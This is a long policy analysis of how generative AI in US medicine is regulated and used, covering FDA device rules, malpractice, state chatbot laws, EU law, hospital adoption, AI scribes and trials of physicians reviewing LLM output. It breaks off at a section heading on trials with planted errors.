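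Independent review is the hardest criterion for an LLM to meet, since the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. A chatbot that links to the current guideline still has a good case for not being a device, because the doctor can compare its advice with the guideline without knowing how the model works. That case is poor if the chatbot gives no sources. If the patient had sepsis and needed treatment within the hour, even the chatbot with links would probably count as a device.

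Now suppose the doctor uploads the patient's chest X-ray and asks what it shows. The chatbot fails the inputs criterion whatever it answers, even if it offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A phone photograph of a rash would also count as a medical image, since FDA includes pictures taken for other purposes once software analyzes them for a medical one. But if the doctor pastes in the radiologist's written report, the question is about text again. Similarly, FDA will regulate software that drafts radiology reports from the image, but will leave alone software that drafts them from the radiologist's findings.

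In September 2026, MedTech Dive quoted a government spokesperson as saying that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the clinical AI company UpDoc had announced in June that FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software with a patient-facing LLM. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, suggests how both statements could be true. It describes UpDoc's product as an LLM that handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the treatment.

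These criteria apply only to software that a company intends for medical use. Companies don't claim that general-purpose chatbots are for medical use, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under FDA's purview. A doctor can therefore upload an X-ray to one and get the kind of answer that would make a purpose-built product a device, without anyone breaking device law.

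The FDA often says it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, law professor I. Glenn Cohen says no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI. For a doctor reading an X-ray, the most relevant written rules are those of hospitals and professional societies.

### How the exemption relies on journals and societies

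The Cures Act cites peer-reviewed clinical studies and clinical practice guidelines as examples of information that exempt software may use. FDA also accepts textbooks, drug labels, government recommendations and reference material from professional organizations. When a specialty society publishes a guideline, it therefore gives developers material they can use to build advice software without FDA review.

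This gives societies an influence over device law that they did not seek. If a cardiology society adds a new blood marker to its heart disease guideline, a risk calculator that uses the marker gains an accepted source for it. FDA may then stop treating the calculator as a priority without having examined the marker or the software. Developers who rely on new kinds of data have no such support, and Covington notes that FDA does not address their products.

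Under the law, publication in a journal counts as a sign of reliability. But journal editors admit that they mostly have to trust what authors say about their use of AI, and journals have published fabricated references. A paper containing errors can therefore pass peer review and become an accepted source for exempt software.

An LLM can also give an unsound answer from a sound guideline. An older program might display the relevant page, but an LLM rewrites it and may omit an exception that applies to the patient. FDA wants the information to include everything material, but it does not routinely check exempt software.

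### How courts and medical boards use society guidance

Society guidance acquires legal force mainly through malpractice suits. Suppose an internist treating a patient with failing kidneys asks a chatbot for the dose of a blood thinner. The chatbot gives the ordinary dose, and the patient bleeds. To win a suit, the patient must prove that the internist fell below the standard of care and that this caused the bleeding.

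The patient's lawyer calls another internist as an expert witness. The expert explains that the drug's label calls for a lower dose and that SGIM tells clinicians not to base a decision on generative AI unless they are confident they can justify it. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence and similar state rules, once an expert accepts a publication as a reliable authority, lawyers can read passages from it to the jury. The defendant's lawyer can respond with the ACP's view that AI may inform a physician's judgment, and with notes showing that the defendant checked the dose. The jury decides how much weight to give each document.

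The AMA's instruction to document AI use in the chart is the easiest of the societies' rules to check. But leaving the chatbot out of the chart didn't cause the bleeding, so the plaintiff can't win the suit on that omission alone. The omission still hurts the internist, because without a record it is difficult to show that any checking took place.

Courts can also demand more than the profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists liable for not giving a young patient a simple test for glaucoma, although experts on both sides agreed that professional standards did not require it at her age. Few courts have followed the decision, but it shows that complying with a society's statement on AI isn't a complete defense.

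State medical boards license physicians and can discipline them even when no patient has been injured. Ohio's medical practice law lets the board discipline a physician, and even revoke their license, for violating the code of ethics of the AMA, a private association. The AMA's AI principles are House of Delegates policies, not part of that code, so ignoring them is not automatically an offense in Ohio. If the AMA moved its rule on documenting AI into the code, Ohio physicians would be legally required to follow it without a vote by the legislature.

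Other boards have general powers over unprofessional conduct and rely on the profession to define it. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which advises the boards but cannot bind them, adopted guidance stating that physicians who use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its recommendations.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate them. FDA could help physicians indirectly by requiring developers to do more testing. But it can't change state malpractice law, so the internist would still be legally responsible for the dose.

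### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has gone further than other states in removing the clinician from a decision. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relax state rules for companies that test AI under an agreement with the state. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a physician's approval. The agreement excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system works alone.

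The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that AI prescribing without physician input puts patients and physicians at risk. The objection has some merit even for renewals, because physicians often learn at a renewal that a patient has become pregnant or that the patient's kidney function has declined. A chatbot can detect these changes only if it asks about them and the patient knows.

Utah argues that patients who can't get an appointment run out of medication, which also does harm. Many physicians approve routine refills in seconds, so the fair comparison is with a hurried refill, not a careful visit. The state's safeguard is modest, though, because even if physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. Utah could settle some of this by publishing how often the system renewed a drug that a physician would have stopped.

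Utah can relax only its own rules. Software that renews prescriptions itself makes no recommendation to a professional, so it can't qualify for the clinical decision support (CDS) exemption, and FDA could treat it as a device. Federal law also requires that prescription drugs be prescribed by a practitioner licensed by law. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill in Congress, would let AI count as such a practitioner where the state allows it and FDA has authorized the product.

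### Proposals to license AI like a clinician

Several physicians and policy experts would accept autonomous AI if it had to earn a license. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed two of them, Eric Bressman and Alon Bergman. Bergman published a detailed scheme in *JAMA* in April 2026 with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel. Under it, an AI system for a rural clinic would go through these stages:

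1. It would take all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams, and score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It would work in the clinic under supervision, as medical residents do, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases.
3. It would receive a license for a defined scope, such as taking histories and suggesting next steps without prescribing.
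4. It would renew the license every year or two and stay under monitoring.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees, and the office's certification would bind the states. Specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residency programs would help set the benchmarks. This would give professional bodies a formal role in federal law, instead of the indirect one they have through the clinical decision support (CDS) exemption.

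Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard made a similar proposal in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarized in Craven's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (2026). They argue that nobody can test every possible exchange with a generative tool before approval, just as nobody tests a physician on every patient. They would leave certification to either FDA or a new public-private board. Google, Patel's employer, would be among the companies that such a board certified.

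The exam is the weakest part of these schemes. LLMs have passed medical licensing questions since 2023, so requiring a median score would exclude few current models. A passing score also means less for a model than for a person, because the exam is designed for people who have spent years with patients and usually know when to call for help. Clinicians would learn more from the supervised period if they had time to review cases properly. Chevon Rariy, a member of FDA's digital health advisory committee, supports the proposal but told Craven that clinicians are too burnt out to audit every output.

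A license also implies that someone can be held responsible, and journals say they refuse to list AI as an author because it cannot be. Revoking a license can end a physician's career but has no such effect on a model. Bergman responds that the institution using the system would carry real responsibility. This meets the objection better than treating the software as a kind of doctor, but the small clinics without physicians that the scheme is meant to help are the least able to bear the liability.

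In a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, FDA considers evaluating generative AI devices in a way inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) broke the news. Benchmark tests would cover medical knowledge and whether the device recognizes emergencies, indicates uncertainty and stays within its purpose. Sending every patient to the emergency room would count as a failure, according to Innolitics. Clinical checks would follow, ranging from a review of past cases to a prospective trial.

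The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would require little evidence, while advising someone with chest pain whether to seek emergency care would require much more, even though both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not reduce the evidence required.

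Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are new names for the verification and validation that device makers already perform. Lenz sees a harder problem in how a developer should set pass marks for a product whose outputs vary. The paper suggests comparing a device with a reference clinician, but DHInsights finds it unclear how that would fit with liability when a patient is harmed. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about whether FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports ranking devices by autonomy and consequences, but wants the scheme to exclude software outside the legal definition of a device.

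None of this is in force. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on October 19 with more than 500 submissions, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### State laws on chatbots

States have moved faster than Congress. Penn LDI counted more than 250 state bills on AI, and California prohibits insurers from using it to deny coverage. Several states have passed laws that apply to clinicians or to the chatbots their patients use.

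| Law | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Clinics must label AI-written messages to patients about clinical matters and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message |
| Utah HB 452 | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must tell users that they are AI |
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | AI may not provide therapy; fines reach $10,000 per violation |
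| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell the patient and must review AI-created records |
| California AB 489 | January 2026 | AI products may not imply that they hold a health care license |

These laws differ from some professional advice and from one another. A California physician who approves an AI-drafted message doesn't have to mention the AI, whereas the ACP would lean toward telling the patient. In Texas, a physician who used AI to reach a diagnosis has to disclose it even after carefully reviewing the output. A physician who sees patients by video in both states has to follow both rules.

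California's exemption also writes the profession's oversight rule into law, and it has the same weakness. A missing label is easy to spot, but nobody can tell from a message whether the physician read it or just clicked "approve". The Illinois ban is simpler, and a state official can check compliance by opening the product. But it covers only products that offer therapy, so a person in distress can still talk to a general chatbot.

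Bressman expects the patchwork to grow as long as FDA and Congress do nothing. The White House has tried to limit state AI laws by executive order, but Bergman points out that an order can't override state law without Congress. Bergman proposes a federal standard for clinical competence, with states regulating supervision, transparency and insurance.

### The position in the European Union

European law has no equivalent of the CDS exemption. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. In a 2017 case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device.

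The chatbot that recommended an antibiotic would therefore probably need outside assessment in Europe, however clearly it cited its guideline, but might not need it in the United States. The European definition also depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, however, so a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside it for the same reason as in the United States.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need outside assessment, which it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the competence and training to do it. The Act is closer to SGIM's position than American law is, because it makes developers partly responsible for oversight through the design of their systems.

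These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and set August 2, 2027, as the date they would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2, 2028, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct high-risk requirements. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had a simpler duty to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

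### Research funders' rules

Public funders face the same problem with applications that journals face with manuscripts. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, issued its rule, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, in July 2025. Since September 25, 2025, if AI substantially developed an application or any section of it, the NIH does not regard the application as the applicants' own ideas and will not consider it.

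If the agency detects the AI use after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct inquiry, recover costs or end the grant. These penalties are heavier than any in the journals' disclosure policies. The rule is also stricter, since many journals let an author use a chatbot to draft a paragraph if the author discloses it, while disclosure does not excuse a violation in an NIH application. The NIH is stricter because a funder pays for a researcher's ideas before any results exist, so a borrowed idea misleads it more than a borrowed sentence would mislead a journal's reader.

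But "substantially developed" is as vague as the journals' "substantial editing". NIH plans to use detection software, which can't determine whether AI supplied an idea or polished the wording. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is less strict and encourages applicants to describe any use of generative AI. NIH bars reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications, and NSF bars them from uploading proposals to tools it hasn't approved.

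The same NIH notice also limits each investigator to six applications a year, a rule adopted after one investigator submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit also restricts honest, prolific researchers, and it would not stop someone from submitting six applications written entirely by AI. But it is much easier to enforce than the notice's first rule, because NIH can count applications without determining how they were written.

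## Which rules reach hospitals and clinics

Which AI tools physicians and nurses use at work depends mostly on what their employer has bought and what the electronic record system offers, and sometimes on what they have on their personal phones. Few of the rules described so far determine this choice. Medical societies may influence it, but there is little evidence that they do.

### How many clinicians use AI at work

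The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81 percent of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. This is the most quoted figure, but the association's full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), defines it more loosely, as physicians reporting "any awareness or use."

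The AMA surveyed 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026, and asked which of 17 uses of AI they "currently incorporate into [their] practice." Of the 1,342 who answered, 72 percent chose at least one, and another 9 percent were unsure which uses their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire had no option for unsure physicians, so its result of 38 percent is more fairly compared with the 72 percent alone, which is a little less than double. Even this comparison is rough, because the AMA has since lengthened the list of uses and begun counting partly completed questionnaires.

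Physicians most often used AI to summarize research and standards of care (39 percent, up from 13 percent in 2024). Only 17 percent used it to help with diagnosis.

Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, surveyed 1,136 US nurses in June and July 2026 and found that 65 percent had used a generative AI tool for work in the past year. The nurses came from a commercial online panel, so they may be more comfortable with such tools than most nurses. Forty nurses who denied any work use in the past year also reported using generative AI for clinical tasks at least weekly. Carter attributes this to the second question having no time limit, but anyone who uses a tool every week has used it within the year, so some of these nurses probably misread a question.

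Hospitals report even wider use. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a survey that 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025 and found that 77 percent used generative AI. The share using LLMs built into the record system nearly doubled, from 31.5 percent in 2024, as reported by Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, to 61 percent in 2025. The 2026 paper describes the 77 percent as more than double the 2024 rate, but that rate counted only built-in LLMs.

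A hospital counts as a user even if only a few of its clinicians use the tool. This helps explain why 73 percent of hospitals had AI note-writing software in 2025, while no more than 30 percent of the physicians in the AMA's survey used AI for any one kind of documentation.

### Whether society guidance gets through

The AMA's report gives no figure for how many physicians know the AMA's AI policy. The available measures of awareness come from other countries and mostly concern guidelines in general. *Physicians' Knowledge, Perceptions and Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* reports that 124 of 146 physicians at a university hospital in Oman were unfamiliar with any ethical guidelines or frameworks on AI in medicine. In a Romanian survey, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, respondents' median rating of their exposure to professional guidelines on AI was the lowest possible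 score.

*Artificial Intelligence in Speech–Language Pathology Practice and Education*, a survey of Saudi clinicians and students, asked respondents what their guidelines said, and 16 described them. Almost all described rules for academic work, such as disclosing ChatGPT in a manuscript, and none described guidance on using AI with patients. However, 13 of the 16 were students, who would naturally think of coursework first.

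For *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (2026), Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues invited all 42 oncologists in Luxembourg to take part in a survey, and 25 replied. All 25 had used LLMs, and five used them for clinical decisions. The researchers recommend the European Society for Medical Oncology's guidance on LLMs, but they do not report whether any of the 25 had heard of it.

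These samples are small, and American physicians may be better informed. But the AMA's survey suggests that societies are not physicians' main source of instruction. Nearly three quarters of physicians had received some training in AI, most often from their employer. Validation by a trusted entity was important to 88 percent of physicians in adopting a tool, compared with 48 percent for a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty. A society could act as the trusted entity, but the statements from the AMA, the ACP and SGIM set out principles and do not validate products.

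Journals may affect clinical use of AI more through the studies they publish than through their rules for authors. When the American Medical Association asked 422 physicians what evidence they look for in deciding whether to use an AI tool, half put peer-reviewed literature among their top two choices.

Society guidance could also reach clinicians through hospital policies, but the federal team's analyses of hospitals do not report which outside guidance those policies cite. Many clinicians may have no policy to consult. In Carter's survey, 47 percent of nurses said their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, 33 percent said it had none, and 21 percent didn't know. The AMA tells physicians to use generative AI only where the practice has a policy. If the nurses are right, physicians in many of the same workplaces cannot use generative AI under that guidance.

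Nobody appears to have compared clinicians' conduct before and after a society issued AI guidance. The rise in AI use since the AMA adopted its principles in November 2024 doesn't show whether they worked, because the AMA was trying to change how physicians use AI, not how much. A hospital could test whether the AMA's instruction to document AI use in the chart changed what physicians do. It could sample charts from before and after that date and compare them with the software's logs, which would show which patients' care had involved AI.

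### Hospital committees and the Joint Commission

Managers and committees usually decide whether a hospital allows a tool. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes how one hospital approved an LLM for its record system. The medical leadership authorized it after working with lawyers, cybersecurity staff and clinicians. The ethics committee classified the project as a practice study, so the hospital could use the tool live without a formal trial protocol. Physicians from several specialties who act as advocates for the record system also helped test the interface and saw a demonstration in a one-hour review session before the launch.

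This is a single case, but national figures also suggest that local review varies a lot. Everson and colleagues found that about a third of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 did not check most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after installation. Generative AI is harder to check because there is often no single right answer to compare its text with.

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, has the most leverage over these committees. US hospitals can use its accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions for payment. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, to spread AI practices to more than 80 percent of US health care organizations. The two published their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, that September.

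The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. An inspector could check whether a hospital has followed some of the guidance's advice, such as naming a person with technical expertise to lead its use of AI, keeping its board informed, and documenting who monitors each tool and how it will train users. The guidance also recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork.

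Other parts are vaguer. Hospitals should tell patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant." A hospital could follow this without telling patients about an AI scribe, though the ACP wants physicians to tell them.

The Joint Commission and CHAI say the guidance draws on CHAI's own work, the National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct, a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a report by a House of Representatives task force. They do not name any medical society's statement, but societies may still have had some influence, since the Joint Commission also read academic research and consulted groups from across health care.

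On June 1, 2026, the Joint Commission began offering a certificate to organizations that meet standards based on this work. Its president, Jonathan Perlin, justified the program partly by saying that more than 80 percent of physicians use AI professionally, according to 24x7 Magazine's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*. That appears to be the AMA's looser figure. The certificate covers how an organization manages AI, not any product. It is voluntary, and organizations can apply without Joint Commission accreditation, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports.

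A hospital that ignores the Joint Commission's program loses a badge but keeps its accreditation. Medical journals got researchers to register trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. The Joint Commission could apply similar pressure by moving a few checkable items, such as the named lead and the training records, into its accreditation standards.

It would then be enforcing rules that the industry helped shape. CHAI's nearly 3,000 member organizations include technology companies and start-ups as well as health systems and patient groups. The joint guidance recommends that hospitals report AI safety events voluntarily and confidentially, partly to avoid a "stifling regulatory burden." Confidentiality encourages hospitals to admit errors, but it also protects vendors by keeping the public from learning which products failed.

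### Insurers and record-system vendors

Malpractice insurers and health insurers can both affect AI use. Malpractice insurers decide whether a policy covers an error involving AI, and physicians in the AMA's survey ranked coverage under standard malpractice insurance among their top requirements for adopting a tool. Health insurers pay for the visits that AI documents. Richwine and colleagues found that 45 percent of hospitals used AI to generate or suggest billing codes, and 30 percent used it to write requests for prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before paying for some treatments.

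An insurer could also enforce the societies' oversight rule by paying for a visit only if the physician had signed the AI-written note. But a signature, like a click on "approve," would not prove that the physician had read it.

The companies that sell electronic record systems more directly influence what clinicians see. Just over half of US hospitals use the system sold by Epic, the largest of these companies. In 2024, according to Everson and colleagues, 49 percent of Epic hospitals used generative AI inside the record system, compared with 16 percent of hospitals on Oracle's system and 3 percent on one aimed at smaller hospitals. Epic's customers tend to be bigger and richer, but after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that they were still about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI in 2025.

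Hospitals depend most on their health record vendor for text that goes to patients. Among hospitals that used AI to write patient portal messages, 77 percent relied only on the vendor's tool, and 67 percent did so for discharge summaries. But 85 percent of hospitals with generative AI used at least one product from another company, and most patient-facing chatbots came from outside suppliers.

A vendor's design can matter as much as the choice of product. A record system that drafts a reply to a patient's question about a drug might show the draft automatically or wait for the physician to ask, and it might let the physician send the reply without scrolling through it. Each setting affects whether the "final review" that the AMA requires takes place, and a physician may never learn that another setting exists. The hospital surveys record which tools hospitals have but not how hospitals set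 them up, so they don't show how often the software makes review easy to skip.

When the AMA asked physicians how they would like to receive training on AI, the most popular answer, at 49 percent, was as part of their training on the record system.

### How AI note-writing tools spread

AI scribes are the best case for comparing how quickly these bodies act. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, AI scribes were adopted more widely in 2025 than any other kind of clinical AI. One vendor, Abridge, grew from about 100 health systems to more than 150, including Kaiser Permanente's 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices.

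| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–September 2024 | 31.5 percent of hospitals report an LLM built into the record system, for any purpose |
| November 2024 | The AMA's delegates adopt principles that require a physician's final review of AI-generated notes; a randomized trial of scribes begins at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) |
| April–October 2025 | 73 percent of hospitals report using AI note-writing software |
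| September 2025 | A Texas law requiring practitioners to review AI-created records takes effect; the Joint Commission and CHAI publish their guidance |
| November–December 2025 | *NEJM AI* publishes two randomized trials of scribes |
| June 2026 | The AMA adopts a policy specifically on AI-written notes |
| August 2026 | The ACP advises physicians to tell patients when a scribe is running |

The AMA's general rule on final review came before AI scribes were widely used, and anyone who knew the rule could have applied it to scribes. But the AMA's policy on AI-written notes and the ACP's advice on disclosure to patients came after most hospitals had the software. The FDA played little part, since scribes built on LLMs reached clinics without its authorization.

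The randomized trials also came after most hospitals had adopted scribes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. After two months, Nabla users had cut their note-writing time by 9.5 percent compared with the control group. DAX users had cut theirs by 1.7 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

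Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving per recorded visit may be larger. Burnout and exhaustion scores also improved somewhat, but the physicians knew which tool they had, and enthusiasm for a new tool can improve such scores. Physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally." The researchers recorded one mild adverse event, but a trial of this size could easily miss rare, serious errors.

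The second trial, from the University of Wisconsin, had a similar result. Scribes reduced exhaustion but did not significantly improve professional fulfillment, according to Consultant360, a clinical news site.

Hospitals' own reports had promised much more. Stanford HAI cites one health system, Sharp HealthCare, that reported an 83 percent reduction in note-writing effort. Studies without a randomized control group have given mixed results:

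- In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 52 to 39 percent after 30 days, but there was no comparison group.
- In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians said that the tool saved them hours a week outside clinic. System logs for the heaviest users showed 13.6 minutes of note-writing saved a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, and burnout did not change significantly.
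- A comparison of 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians found that only 32 percent of users turned the scribe on in most of their visits. The extra revenue came to $167 a month for each clinician, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*.

Clinicians' impressions are therefore a poor guide to how much time an AI scribe saves, and hospitals that bought scribes because of early reports may have expected too much. They could still have good reasons to keep them, since a physician who feels less exhausted may stay in the job longer.

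UCLA's approach was better. According to the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, the health system ran the comparison to choose a product before a system-wide rollout planned for spring 2025, and described it as an operational project, not research. UCLA had randomized evidence from its own physicians before it committed to a product. Other hospitals had to wait until the researchers made the results public, and the journal version appeared about eleven months after the trial ended.

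### Tools the employer has not approved

Committees and accreditors can only oversee tools they know about, but clinicians also use general chatbots without permission, a practice researchers call shadow AI. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues came across it by accident in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026). Between December 2023 and January 2024, they asked 357 Swedish physicians who used AI at work how it had changed their tasks and what had influenced their decision to use it. In the free-text answers, physicians described using tools their employers had not approved, mostly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices.

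Some respondents used generative AI to list possible diagnoses or get a second opinion on a rare case, and others used it for documentation or communicating with patients. They said it saved time and made up for gaps in the hospital's own systems. The survey was not designed to ask about unapproved tools, so it does not measure how common the practice is, and it is now almost three years old.

Petersson and colleagues call this use unauthorized because the employer had not approved the tools and they had not passed the assessment that European law requires of medical devices. The first reason is stronger, since general-purpose chatbots can fall outside European device law.

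American surveys do not show how common unapproved use is either. Carter's 65 percent counts nurses who used any generative AI tool for work, whether or not their employer had approved it. In the AMA's survey, 71 percent of physicians were concerned about patient privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42 percent for the institution's own tools.

Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that hospitals should respond by evaluating tools faster and more openly. Petersson and colleagues likewise warn against relying on prohibition alone, because the tools meet real needs. A ban is also hard to enforce, since a hospital cannot see what a physician types into a private phone. Offering an approved chatbot would let the hospital set privacy terms with the vendor and log the chatbot's use. Physicians who preferred their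 own chatbot could still go back to it without the hospital knowing.

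## Trials of the rule that a clinician must check AI output

Nearly every society statement on generative AI relies on clinicians to check the output, although SGIM doubts that physicians will catch the errors. Since late 2023, researchers have run randomized trials of physicians working with LLMs, first on written cases and later in clinics.

Most of these trials test whether an LLM helps a doctor. Testing the oversight rule instead requires comparing an LLM's answer after a doctor has checked it with the same answer unchecked. Several trials made this comparison as a side analysis, and physicians with an LLM did not clearly outperform the LLM alone in any of them.

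### The first trials with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual references, and a randomly chosen half could also use ChatGPT Plus with GPT-4. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, and chose a final diagnosis and next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

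This trial gave the first strong reason to doubt that a physician's review improves an LLM's answers, but it rests on little data. The researchers ran GPT-4 three times on the same six cases with a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its true lead over physicians working without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used an LLM once or never. The researchers suggested that poor prompting might explain why physicians gained so little, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, points out that the trial did not test this or any other explanation.

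The same group then tested treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions on five cases between November 2023 and April 2024, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher, according to the trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. They also took longer and did not reliably outscore GPT-4 alone, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its review of these trials.

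### Better workflows and a newer model

If physicians were using GPT-4 badly, a better-designed tool should help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 physicians, the same six diagnostic cases, and a version of GPT-4 that had special instructions. The physician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticized both assessments. Physicians who saw the model's assessment first scored 85 percent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for physicians using ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored 87 percent, but the trial did not show a difference between that score and either group's.

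The 75 percent comes from what the second group answered before seeing the model's response, so part of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case twice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the model's second opinion raised the score in 36 percent of cases and lowered it in 8 percent.

Everett and colleagues also found that the model's second opinion was less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the physician had answered first, against 3 percent when the model went first. This happened despite instructions to disregard the physician's answer. A doctor who enters a suspected diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back because the model has seen it.

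Columbia researchers found that clinicians also deferred more to an LLM when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who saw the model's answer first scored almost 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Deferring to a model raises a physician's score when the model is usually right, so in a trial with a strong model and fair cases, deference will look like good collaboration.

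*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists, and a 2026 revision added a randomized trial with GPT-5.4. In the trial, 101 generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans written with GPT-5.4 scored higher than plans written without AI but lower than plans that leading models produced alone.

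The transcripts help explain why. Physicians who used the chatbot exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and they left out many sound recommendations it gave them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, evidently because the physicians' plans and the model's recommendations each included things the other lacked.

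The scoring may exaggerate the physicians' shortfall. Many omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may do without writing down, and the grading software often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Wu and colleagues also compiled their list of possible actions from the suggestions of eight LLMs, and this method may favor LLM answers.

Distrust of machines does not seem to explain the ignored advice well, since doctors often disregard human consultants too. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty followed a consultant's recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the consultant was an AI or a human specialist.

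### Trials with planted errors

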